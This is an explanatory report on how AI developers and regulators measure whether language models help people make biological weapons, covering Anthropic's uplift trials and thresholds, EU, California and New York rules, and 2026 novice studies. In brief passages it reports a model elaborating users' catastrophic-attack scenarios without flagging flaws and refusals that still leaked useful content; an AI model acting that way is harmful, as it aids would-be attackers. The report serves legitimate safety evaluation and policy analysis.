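| Claude Opus 4.6 | Virus protocol | 10, plus 6 controls | 6.6 critical failures on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Virus protocol | 12, plus the same 6 controls | 4.3 critical failures on average |
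| Claude Mythos Preview, no human | Virus protocol | 5 runs | 4.0 critical failures on average |

The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the internet-only group, but nobody produced a protocol that would have worked. The best protocol had two critical failures, and all but two participants had at least four. Anthropic adds that even someone with a perfect protocol would still be far from achieving the result, since the procedure is hard for experts too.

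People using Opus 4.6 made one more critical failure on average than people using the older Opus 4.5, but the newer model was probably not worse. The Opus 4.5 group had four days to use its 16 hours, while the later groups had three, and with ten people in each group, chance alone can produce a difference of that size. People using Mythos Preview made 2.3 fewer critical failures on average than those using Opus 4.6. This difference is more convincing because it is larger and both groups worked under the same conditions, though the groups were still small.

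The most important row may be the one without a human, where the model, working alone with software tools, did about as well as trained biologists who were using it. On this task, at least, the biologists seem to have added little to the model's work, and they did not catch its mistakes. This is mildly reassuring about the present but less so about the future, because a model that stopped making those mistakes would not need an expert's help to write the plan.

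A second Mythos Preview trial gave ten biologists 16 hours to devise a catastrophic scenario. It had no control group, so outside graders used the finished plans to judge how much the model had helped. They found no plan that both relied heavily on the model and was likely to succeed. In several cases the model had added detail to a user's unworkable idea without flagging the problem.

Anthropic also asked more than a dozen experts to rate the model's help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning that the model gave specific information and saved an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave a 3, meaning that its help was comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave a 4.

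### The lower threshold and the higher one

By 2026 Anthropic had largely stopped asking whether its best models could help with known chemical and biological weapons. It now uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for the very scarce expertise that a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon.

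Anthropic's policy on the thresholds also changed. From February 2026, it put less emphasis on ruling a capability in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2* of a digest of the Mythos Preview documents. This is defensible, since a yes-or-no test is a crude way to describe a gradual change. But the old wording was useful because it applied the stricter rules automatically if Anthropic could not show that a model was below the threshold. An overall assessment leaves more room for judgement when the evidence is thin.

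That judgement has become harder. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, described keeping that model at ASL-3 in November 2025 as already "a non-trivial decision". Anthropic placed Mythos Preview below CB-2 in April 2026. In the June card, *Claude Fable 5*, the company again placed its new model below CB-2 but called this a much less clear judgement than before, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the company's policy changes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, placed that model below CB-2 with some uncertainty.

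Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The company found it only modestly different from Mythos 5.1, with several of the same weaknesses, and gave it the expanded biology safeguards that Fable already had. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the two names refer to one underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to anyone, while organisations must apply to use Mythos.

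Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the November decision but doubts the method behind it. The trial results he quotes show steady improvement. Graders estimated that reproducing participants' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in another. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work. Mowshowitz expects someone will eventually find a way around these failings, and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". He also wants to know what number would have triggered the threshold.

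Anthropic has named some numerical thresholds. For Mythos Preview, CB-2 would have become plausible if a third of the experts, and at least three, had rated the model's help at 4. This kind of criterion can detect a jump in the tested model's ability after it has happened, but it gives little warning beforehand, because a rating of 2 or 3 doesn't measure how close the model is to 4. If poor judgement is the main thing holding a model back, a single improvement in judgement could let it use a great deal of ability it already has.

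Anthropic ran the human trials for Mythos Preview on an earlier version of the model, then compared automated test scores to check that the released version had similar abilities. That comparison becomes less informative as scores approach the maximum. Mythos Preview scored 0.94 out of 1 on one of the long virology tasks, which leaves little room to show that a later version is better. Mowshowitz's worry about a missed jump in ability therefore seems justified, though there is no sign that one has occurred.

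### Who sets the threshold and who marks the test

In all these cases, the company that wanted to release the model also set the threshold, chose the tests and interpreted the results. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, by a group of outside readers, accepts Anthropic's conclusion about that model but finds its basis narrow, because it depended heavily on subjective grading by possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. The reviewers were also concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of these risks before release.

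The reviewers also object on technical grounds that a model given a larger budget might have scored higher on a test of RNA sequence design, which Anthropic ran with the company Dyno Therapeutics. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model was limited to two hours and a million tokens (the fragments of text in which models read and write). The reviewers estimate that the humans had two to ten times the resources. Even under those limits, Mythos Preview came close to the leading experts in a comparison with 57 people from the American job market in machine learning and biology.

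Multipliers such as "5x" depend as much on the comparison group as on the model. If the internet-only group in the Opus 4 trial had averaged 12%, the same performance with Claude would have exceeded the fivefold threshold. An average from eight to ten people can easily be off by several points, and recruiting less able controls would lower it further.

The multipliers also don't all measure the same thing. If participants in the Mythos 5.2 trial used their full 16 hours, or two working days, the graders' estimate of 15 days implies a speed-up of about 7.5. On the same assumption, the speed-up for Opus 5.5 was about 4.2. The Mythos 5.2 figure doesn't by itself show that a fivefold threshold was crossed, because it describes how quickly people wrote reports that graders considered infeasible, whereas the Opus 4 ratio compared the quality of plans written in the same time. A threshold stated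 as a multiple means little unless the developer specifies what is being measured and who is being compared.

Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, when models were much weaker. If it compared each model only with the one before, small gains could add up to a large danger without any single step looking alarming. But the 2023 baseline is hard to apply in practice, because a control group recruited in 2026 cannot easily go back to the internet of 2023, and graders who estimate how long a task would have taken without AI are partly guessing.

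Anthropic can point to outside involvement in its testing. Deloitte graded the Opus 4 trial, external experts graded the catastrophic scenarios, and SecureBio helped design several of the automated tests. OpenAI gave SecureBio a week with GPT-5.5 before release, with the biology filters off. That testing found that some of the model's refusals still contained useful parts of the answer, which a developer might not have advertised. Outside graders and testers leave less room for wishful grading, but developers still decide what level of capability is too high.

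Anthropic also concedes the broader point about realism, describing its results as limited measurements made under controlled conditions and saying that tacit knowledge and other practical obstacles remain hard to quantify. It is supporting longer studies of laboratory skill. Some of the remaining secrecy has a legal cause. ASIS, an association of security professionals, quotes a warning by Bengio and colleagues that researchers who study how AI could help with weapons development, or who publish their findings, may inadvertently break national security laws or treaties.

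## 2025 and 2026: laws and codes that require a biology risk assessment

In 2025 the European Union, California and New York began turning this company practice into law. All three require developers of the largest general-purpose models to assess whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, although New York's rules do not take effect until 1 January 2027. None of the rules names a test that every developer must run or sets a limit on how much help a model may give. They cover only general-purpose models, so they do not apply to most specialised biological models.

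### Dates, amendments and the federal challenge

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Its heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those that match or exceed the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The experts who led drafting of the accompanying safety code assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement carried by artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, they warned that the computing threshold might soon no longer match that group of companies.

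Article 55 of the Act requires these companies to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how to do this. Signing the Code is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers may show compliance in other ways. The Commission could not demand information, obtain access to a model or order a recall until 2 August 2026, a year after these duties took effect.

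California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It applies to general models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Amendments weakened SB 53 before it passed. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

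Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, an amendment that replaced it, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The first version required an annual independent audit, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, and barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final text, published by the New York State Senate (2026), contains neither provision and takes most of its definitions from California law.

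The federal government has tried to discourage such laws. An executive order of 11 December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal funding from states with burdensome ones. Mondaq's *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety* notes that an order does not override state law as an act of Congress can. A federal statute could pre-empt SB 53. New York has continued its preparations. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has opened a registration portal and that its Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026.

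It is too early to judge how well enforcement works. The Commission has had its powers for four months, and New York's law has not yet taken effect. California's first public summary of safety incidents is not due until January 2027.

### What counts as a biological risk

The EU Code lists four risks that every signatory must assess. The first covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. It includes significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors, which is close to novice uplift, and significantly increasing the impact they could achieve, which is closer to expert uplift. The Code sets no minimum number of casualties for this risk.

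California and New York both define "catastrophic risk" more narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. For biological weapons, the model must provide "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing the weapon. Helping a novice can count, because "expert-level" describes the assistance rather than the person receiving it.

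Both states exclude information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a general AI model. This sets a baseline much like the internet-only group in an uplift study. The exclusion would probably cover most of what the MIT students got from chatbots in 2023, since the laboratory methods were already published. Troubleshooting is harder to classify. If a model diagnoses why one person's cell culture keeps dying, every fact in its answer may be public even though no web page contains the diagnosis. The statutes leave open whether such an answer is "substantially similar" to public information, although benchmarks such as the Virology Capabilities Test are meant to measure this kind of help.

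### What a developer must do before release

The EU Code comes closest to requiring tests. Signatories must complete a full risk assessment before releasing a model, using evaluations that are at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as at the forefront of the field and beyond best practice. The Code lists human uplift studies as an example method, along with question sets, benchmarks and red-teaming. A company can omit uplift studies if it can justify its other methods as appropriate to the model and the risk.

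The Code gives more guidance on the quality of tests. Its glossary lists ways a company might show that its results are accurate, such as using large enough samples, measuring statistical power and grading blind. Sample size alone would make Anthropic's trials with eight to ten people per group hard to defend. Testers must also try to draw out everything the model can do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the relevant appendix as requiring testers' methods to match the capabilities of the people who might misuse the model.

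Each company sets its own risk tiers. The tiers for biology must be measurable, refer to the model's capabilities and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. The company must also leave a safety margin in case tests underestimate the model, the model later improves or users get around its safeguards.

According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an appendix to the Code requires independent outside evaluators. Exceptions include models no riskier than one already assessed, and a company that uses no outside evaluators must justify this to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. "Independent" means that the evaluator does not depend on the company financially and is free to reach its own conclusions. After release, the company must also give some outside evaluators free access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. This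 would address a weakness of the 2024 studies, in which most participants used models that refused risky questions.

The AI Office receives a Model Report with all the relevant results, any comparison with human scores, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each test. Officials can therefore read some of the model's outputs themselves, unlike readers of a published summary.

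Neither state requires any particular biology test. Under SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a safety framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including how it sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it uses third parties. It must then follow that framework. By the time it releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside involvement, if any. A company therefore has to run a human uplift study if it promises one in its framework, but not if it promises only a benchmark.

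New York's version, the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), covers the same ten subjects but requires the company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. The law firm Morrison Foerster treats the two requirements as identical in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The extra words might still help a regulator reject a vague document.

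The state laws followed company practice more than test results. Legislators in both states noted in their findings that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The EU Code is more openly precautionary. Its preamble invokes the precautionary principle where data on a risk are missing or poor, and says companies should consider where capabilities are heading.

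### What happens after harm

| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Main deadlines | 10 days for a death; 15 days for serious harm to health; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | 15 days | 72 hours |
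| Imminent danger to life | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The deadlines start at different moments. The EU's starts when the company knows, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. California's runs from the discovery of the incident, and New York's from when the company has facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. The difference could matter a good deal for biological incidents, because investigators might need months to establish that an outbreak was deliberate and longer to find out that the person responsible had used a chatbot.

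A worrying test result is not a reportable incident under the California law, the New York law or the EU Code. A biological plot that the police stop in time is also not reportable in the two states, because the relevant definitions require actual harm. The EU Code treats such a plot as a near miss. If the near miss undermines the company's reasons for thinking the model acceptable, the company must update its Model Report and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. Because biological attacks are rare, near misses are likely to be most of the evidence about them, so the state laws leave out the cases that regulators could learn most from.

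The American fines are small for companies of this size. One million dollars is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that only just counts as large. In both states, the main civil penalties apply only to large developers, although smaller frontier developers must also report incidents.

### One inconclusive trial under three laws

Suppose a large developer that has signed the EU Code plans to release a new model in Europe, California and New York in February 2027, when all three sets of rules will be in force. Under its published framework, the model needs stronger safeguards if it at least doubles novices' success at a harmless laboratory task. The developer runs the 100-person trial described at the start of this report and gets a risk ratio of 1.5, with an interval from about 0.75 to 3.0. Because the interval includes both 1 and 2, the trial neither shows uplift nor rules out a doubling.

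Under the EU Code, the developer may go ahead only if it determines that the risk is acceptable with a safety margin included. An interval that extends well past the threshold makes this hard to defend for the current model. The developer could run a larger trial. With 1,000 people and the same success rates, the upper end of the interval would fall to about 1.9, just below the threshold, and the developer would have to explain why such a small margin was enough. It could instead add safeguards, reassess the risk and release the protected model if the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic did something close to this with Claude Opus 4.

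The developer makes that decision itself and does not need the AI Office's approval. The Office may not see the full Model Report until the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if it accepts an interim version first. If the Commission found the reasoning inadequate, it could demand more information, test the model or order its recall. A recall would probably come after people had started using the model.

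In California, the outcome depends on how the developer worded its framework. If the framework requires stronger safeguards unless tests rule out a doubling, releasing the model without those safeguards breaks the law, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. If it requires them only once tests have shown a doubling, the developer can release the model as it is and publish a summary of the trial. The developer could not describe the trial as proof of safety, because the law forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

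The developer could also rewrite its framework. SB 53 allows 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, so the public might learn of a looser threshold only after the release. Companies do change their rules on this point, as Anthropic did in February 2026. SB 53 does not prevent such changes, and it gives no California official the power to block a release.

The only condition New York would add is that a large developer must have a current disclosure statement and have paid its share of the regulator's costs before it deploys a model in the state. The statement covers the company's ownership, addresses and contacts, not biology tests. A company that fails to file one faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. A developer that has filed and paid could release the model on the same terms as in California. The ban in the first version of the Act might have prevented the release, but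 the Attorney General would have had to argue that an inconclusive trial amounted to an unreasonable risk.

### Flexible wording and weak tests

The best argument for laws that leave the choice of test open is that biology tests go out of date quickly, as Anthropic's saturated tests did. A statute that named one of those would now require companies to keep running a test from which they learn little. Legislatures are also slow, and the RAISE Act, which New York lawmakers passed in June 2025, will take effect a year and a half later.

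A fixed requirement could also waste months if companies had to run a wet-lab trial for every minor update. The EU Code avoids this by letting a developer skip some steps for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin. A saturated benchmark could hide a real gain in ability, though the Code does require state-of-the-art benchmarks. It also rules out the shortcut if the developer knows of another difference that would materially raise the risk, so much depends on whether the developer has looked for one.

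One argument against flexible wording is that it discourages developers from making specific commitments. Developers choose their own thresholds and tests under the California and New York laws, so their main legal risk is breaking their own promises. A developer that commits to a large human trial and a numerical threshold therefore faces more legal risk than one that promises to "consider" biological risk. SB 53 encourages disclosures that match industry best practice but does not require them.

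Outsiders may also struggle to notice a breach. ARI, an American advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. This seems right for biology, where a company can redact details to protect public safety and few outsiders could repeat the test. But the law protects employees who report violations and requires companies to keep the unredacted documents for five years.

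Some states are adding outside checks. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a new centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million, will independently evaluate advanced models and help New York's regulator review company frameworks. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires independent audits of compliance. An audit can establish whether a company ran the tests its framework promised, but a company that promised only a weak test can still pass.

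Formal standards could settle more of this, since both state laws require developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards. The main international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation runs its AI work in general and contains no biology test. The Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on the AI Act's "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, which are a separate category from general-purpose models. NIST came closer with the biology appendix to its January 2025 draft, but its later draft on benchmarks is not specific to biology.

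Lawmakers could let developers choose their tests but set stricter standards for what the results must show. A rule could require a company to state, before testing, the smallest effect that would worry it and, afterwards, whether the test could have detected an effect of that size. The same rule would apply to benchmarks, written exercises and wet-lab trials, and would not need updating for each new model. In the example above, the developer would have had to say publicly that 100 people were too few to detect such an effect.

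## February 2026: two studies of novices with different results

In February 2026 two research teams reported studies of novices using the leading language models of mid-2025. In one study, done at a computer, novices with models answered biology questions far more accurately than novices with only the internet. In the other, done in a laboratory, eight weeks with the models did not make novices more likely to finish the main tasks. Both teams offered OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the choice of models cannot explain much of the difference in their results.

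### Biology questions at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Most of the researchers worked at SecureBio or at Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers. The acknowledgements list no outside funder.

Ten of the participants, with backgrounds such as English literature, film and psychology, spent two months answering written questions. Each of them used models for one task and only the internet for the next, so the researchers could compare the same person's results with and without models. The other 47 had a background in science or engineering and could program. Most of them did a single long task, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to work with or without models.

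| Task set | What it covers | Tasks | Time limit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Virology troubleshooting | 60 | 1.5 hours |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical work with human pathogens | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Common laboratory techniques | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | Research skills, such as reading figures | 28 | 1.5 hours |
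| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 18 | 4 hours |
| World Class Biology | Research questions in several parts | 20 | 6 hours |
| ABC-Bench | Programming for biology | 3 | 5 hours |
| Long-Form Virology | A design exercise in six parts | 1 | 13 hours |

Participants with access to models could ask several models the same question and compare the replies. Every half hour, all participants recorded their best answer and their confidence in it.

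Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, so it somewhat overstates the increase in accuracy. In the paper, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. At 5% accuracy, the odds are 5/95, or 0.053, and multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, which is equivalent to 18% accuracy. From the same starting point, the ends of the interval correspond to 12% and 27%.

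The group with models did better on seven of the eight task sets. It scored 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, against 5.1% for the internet-only group, and 41.3% on the pathogen test, against 10.4%. The largest difference was on a programming task, where the scores were 77.8% and 16.7%. Nobody in either group scored any points on another programming task.

Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert scores. Experts averaged 22.2% on the virology test and 31.0% on the pathogen test, but they scored higher than the novices in molecular biology, with 32.5% against 25.3%. The comparison favors the novices, who had up to 90 minutes for each question while the experts had 15 to 30. Extra time alone does not explain the result, because novices without models had the same 90 minutes and their scores hardly improved as they worked.

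Models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the novices' score, and on LAB-Bench they scored 60.5%, compared with 42.2% for the novices. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. This is weak evidence that human judgement helped, because a few participants had found some of the exam's questions posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

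Participants' notes suggest why people made the models' answers worse. About 83% of those with models tried to check the models' answers, and about half were unsure how to interpret differences between models. Someone who cannot tell which of two answers is right will sometimes discard the correct one. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

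Models did not measurably help participants on the long virology exercise. Those with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, a difference that was not significant. Everyone had received the key scientific paper at the start, and the researchers suspect that this meant participants only had to read the right source, not find it. If they are right, some of the uplift on other tasks may have come from models helping people find the right information quickly.

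The paper's strongest policy claim concerns safeguards. According to the abstract, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information, but the main text says only that 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty in their written comments. The software that sorted those comments also recorded at least one refusal by a language model for 22% of participants in the internet-only condition, where nobody was supposed to be using one, so its labels seem to be rough. When the researchers gave the long virology exercise to four models directly, two refused most or all of it. Still, the result shows that safeguards in 2025 seldom hindered questions of this kind, many of which a working biologist might ask.

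The study has other limits. All the written-question results come from ten people, however many questions they answered, and some participants had experience in testing or prompting language models. Participants knew whether they had a model, so expectations may have affected their effort. The available models also changed when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 halfway through, although only 11% of participants used it. These limits are unlikely to have produced a fivefold difference on the virology test, but the interval greatly understates the uncertainty about the size of the effect in a wider population.

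### Eight weeks in a wet lab

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Active Site, a research non-profit, organised the trial. The researchers registered the design before the trial began and the statistical plan before they knew which participants had used models.

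Most participants were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models. The researchers then assigned 77 people to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers, so refusals mattered less than in the 2024 studies.

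Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, chose their own materials from a stock list that included irrelevant items, and could try each task as often as they liked. The tasks used harmless materials to stand in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Scientists judged the finished samples without knowing who had used a model.

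| Task | Successes with models (of 77) | Successes with internet only (of 76) | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 63 | 59 | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 53 | 42 | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| DNA assembly (core) | 12 | 14 | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 14 | 9 | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 8 | 5 | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 4 | 5 | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

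The main measure was success at all three core tasks, and Hong and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups. Four of the 77 people with a model succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without one (6.6%). Taken literally, the risk ratio of 0.79 means that models made success about a fifth less likely. But one more success in the model group would have raised the ratio to 0.99, and two more to 1.18.

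The clearest sign of help was in cell culture, where 69% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet-only group. That difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 51 of 64 succeeded with models and 40 of 64 with only the internet, which was a significant difference (p = 0.025). This second result calls for some caution because the researchers didn't correct for testing several tasks, and they tested only for improvement. The models also seem to have saved time. Half of the group with models had succeeded by about day 31, while the internet-only group took until about day 45 to reach that point.

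Hong and colleagues also tracked how far people got in each task, since someone who fails at the last step has still learned more than someone who never starts. They divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with language models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all but the final step of DNA assembly. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because people must pass the early steps to reach the later ones, so an early lead carries forward. A statistical model that accounts for this gave an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that language models helped people get further.

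Because so few people finished the core tasks, the researchers also ran an analysis they had not planned in advance. They pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated each task's difficulty and each person's skill, so that results from one task could inform the estimates for the others. They estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the analysis's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range. (The upper end matches the one from the raw counts by coincidence.) The probability that models helped was 85.5%, which leaves about one chance in seven that they made no difference or lowered the success rate.

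Mid-2025 models probably gave novices modest help with individual laboratory tasks, but nobody knows whether the models helped with the whole sequence.

The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation paid for the trial. The Forum's members include the companies whose models were tested, which would benefit from a reassuring result. Hong and colleagues say that funders were consulted on the design but had no authority over it. The advance registration, blind judging and published analysis code would also have made it hard to bias the result.

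### What the trial says about a fivefold effect

By the usual statistical standard, the trial rules out a large effect of models on novices' success at this set of tasks, such as a fivefold increase. Five times the internet-only rate would be 33%, or about 25 of the 77 people with models, but only four succeeded. The upper end of the confidence interval, 2.62 times the internet-only rate, corresponds to about 13 people.

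It does not rule out a doubling, which would have meant about ten successes. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They had planned for much higher success rates: 19% without models and 40% with them. Their forecast for cell culture without models was close, at 53%. But they had expected 58.5% of the internet-only group to manage DNA assembly, when 18% did, and 42% to produce the virus, when 12% did.

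The width of the interval depends more here on the number of successes than on the number of participants. The hypothetical 100-person trial at the start of this report had 25 successes, and the top of its interval was four times the bottom. This trial had about 50% more people but only nine successes, and the top of its interval is eleven times the bottom. A trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have the conventional 80% chance of detecting a doubling from a base of 6.6%.

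The ratio also does not carry over to harder work. If one novice in 10,000 could finish a project unaided and one in 2,000 could finish it with a model, the effect would be fivefold, but a trial of this size would almost certainly record no successes in either group. A real attempt to build a dangerous virus would be harder than the trial in several ways. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous process. The harmless virus they made is also generally considered easier to produce than influenza, according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*. However, a determined attacker could take longer than the trial's eight weeks.

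Given the trial's results, policymakers can reject the claim that mid-2025 models made the average novice five times as capable at basic virology tasks. The results are much less reassuring about unusually able novices, trained biologists or later models.

### A ten-person pilot from Los Alamos

An earlier and much smaller laboratory study suggested the opposite. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no wet-lab experience spent about three days trying to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. All ten used the internet, and five also used OpenAI's o1.

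On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 finished, compared with one of the five without it. That is a risk ratio of 3, but random assignment alone would produce a gap at least that large in favour of the o1 group about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three, a ratio of 1.3. The researchers confirmed the protein in samples from three people in the o1 group and two in the other, a ratio of 1.5.

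Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, which would have narrowed any difference between the groups. The researchers call the results consistent with uplift and say they would need more participants to measure it.

The observations of how people used the models are more informative than the scores. In preparatory sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with video and voice, whose instructions often included pressing a red button that the equipment did not have. The o1 model seemed not to make this mistake, but participants complained that its long answers slowed them down. Los Alamos paid for the pilot from its own research fund and a fellowship programme, and OpenAI provided access to the models.

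### What forecasters expected

Before the results of the larger trial were known, Active Site asked the Forecasting Research Institute to collect predictions of them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects.

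| Group | Predicted success, internet only | Predicted success with models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The figures are medians. The virologists were furthest from the result and the superforecasters were closest, but the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Virologists may have forgotten how hard their work is for a beginner.

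Parry and colleagues conclude that models were less useful than expected. This is clearly right in absolute terms, since forecasters overestimated how many novices with models would succeed. The median respondent expected models to raise the success rate by 15 percentage points, from 12% to 27%, but the trial's interval for the difference runs from a loss of 9.9 points to a gain of 6.9. The evidence against the forecasts is weaker when the success rates are compared as a ratio. The expected ratio of 2.25 is inside the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial does not rule out a doubling.

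Respondents also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%. After the results came out, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

Respondents also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of people with models succeeded, compared with 5% of people without them. They estimated that the outbreak risk given this fivefold effect would be about 0.7%, roughly twice their original figure. They therefore did not expect risk to rise in proportion to laboratory skill. This is sensible, since an attacker needs much more than skill, but all these estimates are opinions about an event for which there is very little data.

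### Why the results differ

The two February results are easier to compare on the same scale, because 4.16 is an odds ratio and 0.79 is a risk ratio. If models had multiplied the odds of success in the laboratory by 4.16, about 23% of the group with models would have completed the core tasks, a risk ratio of 3.4. That is above the upper limit of the trial's interval. If the true effect in the computer study was an odds ratio of 2.63, the low end of its interval, the matching risk ratio is 2.4, which is within the trial's interval. Chance may therefore account for some of the gap between the studies, but probably not all of it.

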